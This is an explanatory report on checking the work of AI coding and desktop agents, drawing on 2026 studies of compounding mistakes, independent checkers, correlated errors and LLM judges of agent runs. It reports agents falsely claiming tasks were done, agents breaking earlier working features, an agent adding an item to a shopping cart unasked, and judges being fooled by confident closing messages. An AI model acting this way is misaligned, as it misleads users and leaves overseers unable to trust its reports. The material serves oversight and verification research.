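Later requests might fail because agents write code that is hard to build on, or because the code contains mistakes that nobody caught. To separate these explanations, the researchers gave agents the same request on two versions of a program, one written by developers and one by the agent. The agent had retried each earlier request until it passed, so both versions passed all the hidden tests up to that point. Across eleven models, the success rate was on average one percentage point lower on agent code than on developer code, with differences ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher.

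In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) found larger differences with older models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They removed working functions from real projects, had agents rewrite them, then gave the agents a further task on either the rewritten or the original code. The agents' success rate was up to 13.1 points lower on agent code, even though that code had passed its tests. But in four of the 16 comparisons, the agents did as well or better on agent code.

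Newer models may write better code, but the studies also excluded different cases. Cuadron and Gupta dropped 14 chains because a model had passed a hidden test when building on the developers' code but failed it when building on its own. They concluded that those tests relied on details of the developers' version. That rule is reasonable, but it also removes some cases where agent code was the worse base. Patel and colleagues found that differences in input validation and error handling were among the best predictors of later failure, and ordinary tests can miss such differences. Tested agent code therefore seems to be a good base mainly for the behavior the tests cover.

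Unnoticed mistakes had a much larger effect. The researchers restarted chains just after an agent had submitted faulty work as finished, then gave the agent the next request. They counted only failures of the new request's own tests, so the old mistake did not count twice. The average failure rate was 27%, compared with 9% after a request that had passed.

Part of the increase has another cause. Difficult requests tend to come close together, so the request after a mistake is often harder than average. For three models, the researchers therefore tried the same requests on the developers' code:

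| Next request's failure rate | After a request that passed | After an unnoticed mistake | Same requests as in the previous column, on developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 16.9% | 30.4% | Not tested |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.9% | 29.3% | Not tested |

The last two columns give the fairer comparison. The faulty code raised the failure rate by about 9 points for Claude Fable 5, 15 for GPT-6 Astra and 19 for Kimi K3. The increase for Claude Fable 5 could be due to chance, but the other two are clearer. Starting a new conversation on the same faulty code did not help, which suggests that the code caused the problem, not a cluttered context.

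*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites another benchmark, ChainSWE, with a similar result. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when starting from correct code but only 36.5% when building on their own earlier changes. About half of the later failures were on bugs that the same agents could fix from correct code.

### How a mistake spreads and lasts

Agents often break something that used to work. This accounted for 44% of first failures in BOBA-Bench, and in most of those cases the agent broke a feature it had added earlier in the chain.

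In one case, GPT-5.6 had to add three decorators to cleo, a library for building command-line programs. A decorator is a label a programmer writes above a function, in this case to turn it into a command. Each decorator worked on its own, and the request passed. The next request was to let programmers combine the three on one function, and the specification didn't cover using them separately. The agent, which now had a fresh context, checked the project's history for behavior it should preserve. Because the decorators were new, it concluded that there was none and rewrote two of them so that neither worked alone.

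All 41 visible tests for that part of the program passed, and so did the new request's hidden test. But two hidden tests from the previous request failed, and they kept failing until the end of the chain. Four other models broke the same two tests, while five completed the request correctly.

In 38.5% of first failures, all the tests for the new request passed and only older behavior broke, so someone who tried only the new feature would have approved the work.

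Agents usually did not repair such damage later. Of the 12,401 tests that failed at some point, only 27% ever passed again, usually within one or two requests. Requests also failed more often as mistakes accumulated. In the restarted chains, requests failed 8% to 12% of the time when the work they built on had no unresolved mistakes, and 28% to 39% of the time when it had two. Some of that difference arises because difficult chains collect more mistakes.

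Mistakes can also persist within a single job. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), people marked the first wrong step in agents' runs on software, command-line and scientific tasks. After that step, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the mistake. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. That ratio probably exaggerates the harm from any one mistake, because a hard task can produce several wrong steps in a row.

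The closest evidence for office work is in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026). The researchers gave models pairs of edits in which the second reversed the first. For example, a model had to split an accounting ledger into files by type of expense, then merge them again. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the original document. After 20 edits, the three best models had damaged an average of 25% of the content. Python code was the only one of 52 kinds of document that most models kept almost intact.

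The damage did not compound at a constant rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8% after the first pair of edits and 80.9% after ten pairs. If every pair had done as much harm as the first, it would have scored about 72%. The tested models date from spring 2026, and they mostly rewrote whole documents where a script could sometimes have made a smaller change. But basic file and coding tools did not help the four models that Laban and colleagues tested with them.

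### Another agent as the reviewer

An obvious remedy is to have a second agent review each result before the next request. Cuadron and Gupta tested this with 1,090 faulty programs that agents had submitted as finished, each paired with a correct program that the same model had written for the same request. Ten models reviewed all 2,180 programs without being told which model had written each one, and could write and run tests.

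Seven of the models accepted 77% to 95% of the faulty programs. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter, but they still accepted 40% to 55% of the faulty programs and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. On average, reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, accepted about 92% of the correct programs and 77% of the faulty ones, so its approval multiplies the odds that a program is correct by only about 1.2. In the terminal study, the factor for agents' own first checks was about 2.3. The comparison is slightly unfair to the reviewers, because the maker of every faulty program here had already missed its errors, and the easier errors were gone.

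The strict models also accepted 68% to 82% of their own faulty programs, but only 37% to 52% of those written by other models. A different model is therefore a better reviewer in this respect, although a reviewer with its own evidence, such as the shop's payment records, would have much more information to judge by.

### What one message from outside repairs

The researchers next tested how much an agent can repair when told that its work is wrong. The message said only that outside verification had failed and that the agent should fix the program.

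Five models received this message in the same conversation where they had made the mistake. In one round, they repaired 29% to 45% of their mistakes. After a successful repair, the next request failed 3% to 12% of the time, about as often as after work that had been right from the start. After a failed repair, the next request failed 23% to 31% of the time. The repaired mistakes were probably the easier ones, so the repair may not explain the whole difference.

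The researchers also used the message throughout the chains, with a fresh context for each repair. Average completion across the ten models rose from 51% to 59%. GLM-5.3 gained 22 points and GPT-5.6 only one. But the share of chains in which the agent broke a working test also rose, by 3 to 9 points. An agent with a fresh context has to work out how the program functions before repairing it, and can easily damage another part.

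Models repaired more of their mistakes when the message named the failing tests. In one round, GPT-5.6 repaired 46% of its mistakes after this message and 30% after a vague one, while Kimi K3 repaired 47% and about 30%. Repeating the vague message took about three rounds to reach the same rates, and no round after the fourth added more than three points. With fresh contexts, naming the tests raised Claude Opus 5.5's repair rate from 17% to 45%, but 12% of these repairs broke a working test, compared with 7% of those made after the vague message.

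All these messages came from the hidden tests, which never overlooked a failure they covered. A real checker makes mistakes, so the researchers also had the checker reject correct work at random. In this test, the agent kept the same conversation throughout the chain:

| Checker | Chains completed by GPT-5.6, of 100 | Chains completed by GPT-6 Astra, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 49 |
| Never rejects correct work | 60 | 64 |
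| Rejects 10% of correct work | 58 | 64 |
| Rejects 30% of correct work | 46 | 61 |
| Rejects 50% of correct work | 47 | 53 |

Occasional false alarms, in which correct work was rejected, did little harm because the agent still left the work in a passing state about 98% of the time. Frequent false alarms removed most of the benefit of checking and took up about a third of all model calls. They seem more dangerous with a fresh context, where 3.5% to 11.4% of them led the agent to break something that worked. For Claude Opus 5.5, rejecting half of the correct work eliminated the gain from checking.

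### Checking a result before the next task uses it

These results support checking work before anything else depends on it. For the refund list, the owner could proceed as follows:

1. Save the last version that passed its checks, and decide what to compare the new result with. Here that is the record of what each customer paid.
2. When the agent reports that the list is finished, hold back the next task and compare the refunds with the payments.
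3. Repeat the checks that earlier results passed, since new work often breaks old work. If the agent also edited the shop's rounding code, for example, try an ordinary sale.
4. If something is wrong, describe it exactly. "Order 1001 has a refund of 144 euros, but the customer paid 120" is more useful than "the list is wrong."
5. After a repair, run all the checks again, including those that passed the first time.
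6. If the result is still wrong after three or four attempts, return to the saved version and correct the instructions, or do that part by hand.
7. Let the desktop agent use the list only after it has passed.

Waiting until the end to check the work makes an undetected mistake much more likely. If each task has a 5% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 23% after five tasks and 64% after 20. The owner may also have to redo several later tasks that used the faulty result.

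Not every result needs an immediate check. Peng and colleagues distinguish the amount of work from the number of steps that depend on one another. A hundred separate file renames are a lot of work, but a mistake in one does not affect the others. The refund list is a single file, but the payments, customer messages, sales figures and tax calculation all depend on it, so the owner should check it first. The owner can wait to check the cash forecast until someone needs it.

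## Choosing a checker that did not do the work

An independent check, such as comparing the refund list with the shop's payment records, does not rely on the maker's reasoning, tests or report. Most checks are independent in only some ways.

### What can be made independent

Sion and April start from a standard for critical software, which separates the people who verify a system from those who build it. With agents, the owner can separate four things:

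| What to separate | How | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Start the checker in a fresh context, without the maker's conversation or notes | The same model may misread the task in the same way |
| Model | Use a model from another developer | Both models may lack the same fact |
| Specification and tests | Take the expected results from a specification or outside records, before the checker sees the work | The specification or the records may be wrong |
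| Control | Have a person or a fixed program start and stop the checker | The checker may still be bad at finding errors |

Sion and April also warn about incentives. A checker that succeeds only when the work passes has the same goal as the maker.

An agent that can edit the test files has some control over the check on its own work. In its guidance for engineers, Anthropic recommends writing a test that reproduces a bug, confirming that the test fails for the expected reason, and only then asking the agent to fix the bug. A hook, a small program that the harness runs automatically, can block the agent from editing that test. Anthropic recommends that a separate checker with a fresh context give the final verdict, in addition to the tests the agent runs while it works.

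### The chance that two checks miss the same error

Let *a* be the share of wrong results that one check misses, *b* the share that a second check misses, and *r* the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is:

*ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

The formula comes from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026). The first term, *ab*, is the share of errors both checks would miss if their misses were unrelated. The second term adds the overlap from both checks having trouble with the same errors.

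Suppose each check misses 40% of wrong results, about the rate for agents' own first checks in the terminal study. Of 100 wrong results, this many get past both:

| Correlation | Calculation | Wrong results that pass both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 + 0 × 0.24 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 | 28 |
| 1 | 0.16 + 1 × 0.24 | 40 |

At a correlation of 1, the second check adds nothing. But a low correlation is only useful if the second check is also reasonably good. With the same first check, a second check that misses 20% of errors at a correlation of 0.5 leaves about 18 wrong results, while one that misses 50% at a correlation of 0 leaves 20.

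The correlation is also an average over many kinds of error, so two models that usually fail on different tasks may still both assume that the shop's prices exclude tax.

### How often models share mistakes

Different models share many mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where unrelated errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The study estimates that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges, which is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39).

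A checker model from another developer is somewhat less likely to make the same errors as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but so do more accurate models. The most accurate checker available may therefore also be one of the least independent.

Gorbett and colleagues tested how much it helps to pair models from different families. They had 15 openly available models judge statements as true or false, and used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families, but the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families (8.9%, compared with 9.8%). With another type, that share was slightly higher for different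 families (8.9%, compared with 8.4%). It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered much more than whether the two models came from different families.

The researchers also found a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers. In the refund job, the owner could ask two models whether the prices include tax and, separately, whether they exclude it. If a model answers yes to both questions, one of its answers must be wrong. But if both models consistently say that the prices exclude tax, the test does not show whether they are right.

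Another approach is to have a second agent write its own program and compare the results. Engineers call this N-version programming, and an experiment in 1986 showed that programs written by separate people often fail on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents in three programming languages. In a million test inputs, there were 429 on which at least two programs failed, compared with 115 expected if the failures were unrelated.

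Many of these failures had the same cause. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Several calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared across different agents and languages. Even so, taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million.

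A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), used twelve models on 224 problems and found a smaller benefit. Majority votes among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all five programs, the vote achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. Failures overlapped most on unusual inputs, such as the largest value a program has to accept.

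If two agents calculate the refunds separately and disagree, the owner learns that at least one is wrong. But the owner learns little if both get 144 euros, because both used an order list that leaves out tax.

### What a fresh context changes

Models judge their own work more leniently in the conversation where they produced it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code changes and other actions, either in a fresh context or as a continuation of the conversation that produced them. In one coding test, the model rated a correct change above an incorrect one about 99% of the time in a fresh context. This fell to 92% when the model rated its change in the next message, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the change in a single reply.

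The ratings rose mainly for incorrect work, which is where a check matters most. In one security test, models were five times as likely to approve unsafe code that a planted instruction had just led them to write. More reasoning before the rating did not consistently help.

Telling a model "you wrote this" in a fresh context had little effect. The bias seems to come from the conversation, so an orchestrator should give the files to a new agent rather than ask the worker whether it is sure. The new agent has to read the files again, which takes time and money, but this is one of the easiest kinds of independence to arrange.

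A checker with a fresh context may still favor work done by the same model. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models often favor solutions that resemble their own reasoning. As models got stronger, they became less effective at checking themselves and more effective at checking models from other families. This is a reason to use a checker from a different model family, as well as a fresh context.

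### Writing tests before and after seeing the code

Sion and April propose that a person first approve a verification contract, a list of what someone must demonstrate before the work is accepted. Each requirement comes with claims that a test could disprove and the evidence needed for each claim. In their example, users of a service may read only their own documents, and one claim is that no list, search or export ever returns another user's document. The evidence includes tests that try sequences of requests, and the tests must catch every fault planted in the access rules. Unclear points go into the contract as open questions, so the checker does not settle them by guessing.

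The checking then has two phases:

1. **Before seeing the code.** The checker gets the specification and the names it needs to call the program. It writes tests, and the harness locks them.
2. **After seeing the code.** The checker reads the program and adds tests for its weak points. It also gets copies of the program with small faults that its tests missed, and can add tests that catch them. It cannot change the tests from the first phase.

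If a test fails, the maker receives the input, the program's behavior and the claim that behavior contradicted. The maker does not see the test, so it cannot write code just to pass it. The checker does not repair anything, because it would then be judging its own work.

Sion and April tried the two phases, though not the contract, on three small web services with 46 planted faults. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times. The alternative checker was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The last two columns show how many of the 15 finished programs the tests would have blocked, although all 15 were correct:

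| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults found | Correct programs blocked | Blocked after repairing the test runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, fresh context, before seeing the code | 90.6% | 13 | 6 |
| Same model, fresh context, after seeing the code | 93.7% | 11 | 6 |
| Same model, fresh context, both phases | 95.4% | 14 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, both phases | 85.1% | 4 | 0 |

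A fresh context therefore helped, but also switching to a different model brought no further improvement. The two-phase checker that used the same model as the builder did better than the builder on 11 faults, worse on one and equally well on 34. The improvement came from two of the three services.

The result for GPT-5.5 is weak evidence against using a different model in general. The study compares only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may be worse at writing tests. It also used about half as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) as the other model, so it may have tested less.

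The percentages cover only planted faults, because the builder made no real errors. Errors an agent makes by itself may be harder or easier to find.

Most of the blocks happened because the test runner could not run one common type of test and reported those tests as failures. After that was fixed, the two-phase checker still blocked eight of the 15 programs, even though only about 1% of its tests were wrong. A single wrong test is enough to block a program, and most of the wrong tests required something the specification had left open. A checker should therefore report "could not run" separately from "failed", and a person should decide whether a test is right when the maker disputes it.

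Starting from the specification also produced useful questions. The researchers had deliberately left five points unclear in one service. The same model raised two of them in most runs when it began without the code. The builder, the checker that began with the code, and GPT-5.5 never raised either. In the refund job, a similar question would be whether the prices include tax.

### When a different model helps

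Other studies give stronger support for using a second model, particularly for documents. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) with 150 planted errors. Two fresh-context reviews by Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors, GPT-5.4 found 64, and both missed the same 65. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have shared about 54, so the formula gives a correlation of roughly 0.3 between their misses.

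But GPT-5.4 may also have been the better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could be chance. A small, cheap model from a third family did no better than Claude at checking Claude's work. Claude was the best reviewer of code, but the other models were better on tutorials. The figures are also uncertain because Claude's three rounds of reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the comparison uses the best round.

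The order of the two models can matter more than their being different. In Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, one model wrote a program, and a reviewer then read it and submitted either the original or a corrected version. The reviewer could not run the code. These are the shares of 116 programming problems solved:

| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
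|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 repaired three of Claude's failed programs and broke 13 that worked. A reviewer that could only report problems would not have directly broken the working programs, which supports Sion and April's rule against letting the checker make repairs.

The cheapest good choice was Claude with no reviewer. It solved more problems than GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer, at about half the cost. It therefore makes sense to give the work to the stronger model before paying for a second one. If a job still needs a reviewer, the reviewer's ability seems to matter more than whether it comes from a different developer.

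### Why a specification can catch what a reader misses

Zietsman (2026) argues in *The Specification as Quality Gate* that changing the model does not solve the main problem, because a reviewer with only the code can compare it with general knowledge but not with what the user wanted. Zietsman tested this in three small experiments. Each had five planted errors, and each model reviewed every error five times.

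Claude found every textbook programming error but did less well when an error broke a convention from a specialist field. In the first attempt at this test, comments in the code stated the right convention, so the reviewer could compare the code with the comments. After Zietsman made the comments neutral, Claude missed one error in all five reviews. In that error, the program estimated interest rates by a method that looks reasonable but is not the one bond markets use.

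The third experiment used four reviewing tools from three model families. One program had swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Claude described the swapped values as correct in all five of its reviews, while Google's Gemini found the error every time. Another program lacked a medical coding rule, and none of the four tools found the omission in 20 reviews in total. Using a different model helped only when that model had learned the rule.

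Tests written from the specifications caught all the errors. This shows that a test can catch an error that every reviewer misses, if someone has written down the rule that the error breaks. The experiments do not show how many errors tests written from ordinary specifications would catch, because the person who wrote the tests already knew where the errors were.

Finding the tax error by reading the refund script requires knowing how this shop exports its orders, which no model can have learned in training. A test based on the rule "a customer who paid 120 euros gets 120 back" can catch the error without that knowledge.

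Running the code also shows what it does, so the checker doesn't have to work that out by reading. But being able to run tests is not enough, since the reviewers in BOBA-Bench could run them and were still right only 53% of the time. A test also needs a correct expected result and a specification that covers the case.

### An evaluator that uses the finished application

Some faults appear only when someone uses the application, so a test that calls the program directly can miss them. In March 2026 Anthropic described a system of three Claude agents for building web applications. A planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a specification. A generator writes the application. An evaluator then opens it in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and checks its data and its connections to other programs.

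In the first version, the generator built one feature at a time. Before building each feature, the generator and the evaluator agreed on what the feature had to do and how to test it. One agreement, for a level editor, had 27 criteria. The evaluator graded the design, the functions and the code, and if any grade was too low, the generator had to try again.

This agreement resembles Sion and April's contract, but no person approves it. The generator helps set the standard for its own work, and both agents use the same model. If the planner misunderstands the request, the evaluator may follow the agreement and still check the wrong thing.

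Anthropic's engineer compared the three-agent system with a single agent by asking each for a program that makes video games. The single agent produced a neat-looking application, but its game did not respond to the controls. The three agents produced a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost. This is one example, and the evaluator does not account for the whole difference, because the planner had also asked for many more features.

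At first, the evaluator found real problems but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tested only the obvious cases. The engineer read its logs for judgments that seemed wrong and changed its instructions. After several rounds of this, its grading was reasonable, but it still missed small layout problems and errors in hard-to-reach features.

With the newer Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the feature-by-feature agreements and had the evaluator check the application only after the generator had built a complete version. The system built a music program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator found that the record button changed appearance but did not record sound, and that users could not move clips along the timeline. It could not judge the music because Claude cannot hear.

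The engineer concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is near the limit of what the model can do alone, but that it had become an unnecessary expense for easier tasks. As models change, an evaluator needs to be retuned or removed, and someone has to compare its judgments with a person's to decide which to do.

### A checker for the refund list

The refund job needs something much cheaper: an ordinary program that compares the refund list with the payments.

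The owner first downloads the charges and earlier refunds from the payment provider. The coding agent should not prepare this file, because it could carry the same mistake into it. The owner then approves a short contract:

- Each of the 200 orders appears exactly once.
- Each refund equals the amount charged, minus any earlier refund, in the same currency.
- An order without a matching payment goes to the owner.

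A new agent with a fresh context writes the comparison program from this contract. It sees the column names in the payment file but not the refund script or the coding agent's tests or report. The choice of model matters less here than in a review that relies on judgment, because the expected amounts come from the payment records.

The checker can also misread the payment file, because some providers list both the amount the customer paid and the smaller amount the shop received after fees. The owner can compare a few rows with customers' receipts to make sure the program uses the right column.

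Next, the owner tests the checker on a short list with known answers. The correct version should pass. Copies with a refund that is 20% too high, a repeated order, two swapped amounts and a missing payment should all produce warnings. If the checker cannot read a row, it should report that and not count the row as right or wrong.

The harness then locks the program and runs it on the real list whenever the coding agent reports that the list is finished. The coding agent cannot skip this step or edit the program. The output might include these rows:

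| Order | Charged | Refunded earlier | Expected refund | Refund on the list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 | 120 | 0 | 120 | 144 | Stop: 24 too much |
| 1002 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 72 | Stop: 32 too much |
| 1003 | Not found | Not found | Unknown | 36 | Ask the owner |

The second row also shows the partial refund from November that the coding agent forgot. A second agent reading the script could have missed it too, because the refund doesn't appear in the order list.

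The checker doesn't change any of the amounts. It sends the failed rows back to the coding agent, which has to find the cause and produce a new list. If most of the refunds are exactly 1.2 times the charge, the cause is probably the line that adds tax.

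## Checking what a desktop agent changed

Suppose the refund list has passed its check, and the desktop agent types the amounts into the accounting program and reports that all the refunds are in. That report still needs checking, because even with a correct list the agent can skip a customer, type into the wrong row or leave an entry unsaved.

### Why the screen is weak evidence

Software projects often have tests that anyone can rerun, but an accounting program has no test for whether today's refunds are right. Someone has to write the conditions that a correct result must meet for each job.

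A screenshot shows only what is on the screen. If the window has room for 25 of 200 refunds, the screenshot leaves out the other 175. A filter may hide some rows, and another window may cover an error message.

A change can also look finished before the program has stored it. An amount field shows 120 after the agent types it, even if the agent never clicks "Save". In *ComponentBench*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how often this causes failures in 2,910 short web tasks, such as choosing a date or editing a table. They used fixed rules to sort 8,864 failed runs by cause, and in 11.6% the main cause was a missing "Apply", "Save" or similar step. When a language model sorted one agent model's failures, the share was 20%. In editable tables, agents found the right row but failed to open it for editing or to confirm the new value. The tasks ran in a browser, but many accounting programs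 use similar tables.

### How often agents report work they have not done

A false completion is a report that a task is done when it is not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counts false completions in two sets of runs. One set has 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a newer version of the customer-service benchmark τ-Bench that adds a phone company to the original airline and shop. A program compares each run's final records with the correct ones, and 1,730 runs failed this check.

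In the airline and shop tasks, 45% to 48% of the failures were false completions. For example, the agent might tell a customer that a refund was on its way when the database showed no refund. In the other failures, the agent admitted the failure or its closing message was unclear. Across all 9,876 runs, including successful ones, about 6% ended in a clear false completion.

False completions made up only 3% of failures in the phone company's tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the result. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can check, but the evidence comes from one kind of task and only 15 false completions. The share also differed between models. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action should have worked without checking that it had.

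The other set comes from AppWorld, where agents write code to use simulated apps for shopping, payments and music, then report success or failure. In 1,879 failed runs where the agent filed a report, it claimed success 75.8% of the time. This is a poor estimate for current agents, because the models were old ones such as GPT-4o, and Advani left out runs with no report and agent designs that always report success. Among these failed runs, agents claimed success more often on the easiest tasks (88.2%) than on the hardest (70.1%), so an agent's report isn't more trustworthy just because the task is easy.

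### What a judge misses when it reads the record

A common way to monitor agents is to have another language model read the record of the run and judge whether the task is complete. Advani used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well such judges detect false completions.

The judge gives every run a suspicion score, and AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false completion scores higher than a randomly chosen real success. Suppose two false completions score 0.9 and 0.4, and two real successes score 0.6 and 0.2. The false completion scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

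On tau2-bench, five judge models with several kinds of instructions scored at most 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agent had not seen, did not help. They relied heavily on the tone of the closing message. They rated runs that ended with words like "successfully" as more complete than runs that ended with an admission of failure, regardless of what had actually happened.

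Simple text classifiers count words and pairs of words, and learn from labeled runs which ones tend to accompany false completions. They scored about 0.83 on tasks they had not seen in training. When Advani trained one on airline tasks and tested it on shop tasks, or the reverse, its score fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. With 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new field, its score recovered to about 0.8. When it flagged a tenth of all runs, it caught 72% of the false completions, but half of its warnings were false alarms. Advani therefore recommends it only for choosing which runs to examine.

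The paper also reports that the classifier catches four to eight times as many false completions as the best judge for the same number of warnings. This comparison appears unfair because the two tests had different shares of false completions. They made up nearly half the runs in the judges' test, while the classifier's results imply about 7% in its own. If half the runs are false completions, a judge allowed to flag only a tenth of the runs can catch at most about a fifth of them. The AUROC scores do not have this problem.

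On AppWorld, the best judge had an AUROC of 0.54 and the best classifier 0.95, using only the sequence of requests the agent had sent to the apps. According to Advani, the judges took a long sequence as a sign of completion, even if the agent had only looked things up. Every run in this comparison had failed, and the AUROC measured how well each method separated false claims of success from honest admissions of failure, so the scores do not measure how well either method separates finished work from unfinished work. A perfect judge of completion would reject every run and score about 0.5.

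Models newer than these judges are now available and may be harder to mislead, but none of the judges could look at the database, and newer models in their place couldn't either. A shop owner who gives a chatbot the desktop agent's report and asks whether the refunds went through is relying on the same kind of evidence.

### Four principles for judging from screenshots

Better use of the record can still help a great deal. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a system from Microsoft Research and the company Browserbase that judges web tasks from the screenshots, the list of actions and the agent's final answer. They recommend four principles:

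- **Use specific criteria that do not overlap.** One model writes the criteria from the task alone, before any model sees the run. Otherwise it tends to write criteria that fit what the agent did. The criteria must not add requirements the user never stated, and one early mistake should not cost the agent points several times over.
- **Score the work and the result separately.** An agent that finds the right product but meets a login page it cannot pass has worked well, yet the user still has no product. The system gives a score for the work and a separate yes or no for the result.
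- **Separate avoidable failures from unavoidable ones.** An item that is out of stock should not count against the agent's work. Choosing the wrong item or inventing a fact should.
- **Use all the screenshots, but only a few for each question.** The system rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion, then examines the most relevant ones for each. A judge that sees only the last few can miss an earlier mistake, and one that gets them all at once can overlook it.

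The system also searches separately for side effects, which nobody can list fully in advance. In one run, the user asked the agent only to compare shipping options for a car part, but the agent added the part to the shopping cart.

The results below cover 140 runs labeled by the company's own experts and 106 labeled by outside annotators. The simpler judge, from an earlier benchmark called WebVoyager, appears with its original model and with the newer GPT-5.2, which the Microsoft system also used:

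| Judge | Failed runs accepted, own experts | Failed runs accepted, outside annotators | Agreement on the result (kappa), outside annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o | 45% | 60% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager's judge with GPT-5.2 | 10% | 28% | 0.36 |
| Microsoft's system with GPT-5.2 | 1% | 8% | 0.58 |

Two people who labeled the same runs agreed at a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57, so the system agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The outside labels are the better test because the researchers had used the 140 runs to develop the system. The system was strict, rejecting just under a third of the runs that people counted as successes.

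Some of the agreement came from annotators being persuaded by the system's reasoning. In another comparison, kappa rose from 0.39 to 0.63 after the outside annotators saw that reasoning. Of the 34 verdicts they changed, 31 went from success to failure. Many of these changes were probably justified. For example, one annotator had initially given credit to an agent that found a list of maps but never gave it to the user.

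However, the people and the system looked at the same screenshots, so they can wrongly agree that an entry is correct if it looks right on the screen but was never saved.

### Querying the end state with a program

A program can avoid this problem by reading the stored result directly. Guan and colleagues wrote such a check for each of their tasks. One page shows three similar small tables, called Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent has to filter Invoices to show late payments in euros, then click "Apply". The program passes the task only if:

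1. The payment filter in Invoices is set to "Late".
2. The currency filter in Invoices is set to "EUR".
3. The agent has applied both with the button that belongs to Invoices.
4. Orders and Payouts are still unfiltered.

The third condition catches a choice the agent made but never confirmed. The fourth catches an agent that filters all three tables, which a check of Invoices alone would miss. Choosing the wrong target was the main cause of 11.2% of failures when the fixed rules sorted them, and of 31.6% when a model did.

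A test program can be too narrow, because it accepts only the outcomes its author thought of. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) had two researchers review runs that the test programs of OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, had marked as failures. For an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested on 361 tasks, both reviewers agreed that 34 of these runs were correct. In one, the agent had to name a photo after the mountain it showed and chose "Mount Huashan", but the program's list contained only variants such as "Mount Hua". The reviewers found no run that a program had wrongly accepted.

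A program is a good way to check the refund job because each customer has one right amount. It would not suit a task like "Make this presentation clearer", where many different results could be right.

### Sending a second agent to look

When nobody has written a check, a second agent can inspect the live machine after the first has stopped. Two unrelated systems from October 2026, both called VeriCUA, do this.

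*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from Google and the University of Hong Kong, describes a verifier that first finds out which applications are on the machine and where they keep their data. It then splits the user's instruction into separate requirements and checks each one by reading files, databases, settings or the screen. Counts must match exactly, so "record one video" means exactly one new video. In one test, the agent had recorded three clips. Two simpler checks accepted the run, but the verifier found the three clips in the phone's media records.

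Under the rules, the verifier can use the agent's own report to decide where to look, but not to confirm a requirement. It needs one reading of stored data to confirm a requirement, and two separate readings that contradict the requirement to reject it. If the evidence is inconclusive, the verifier gives no verdict.

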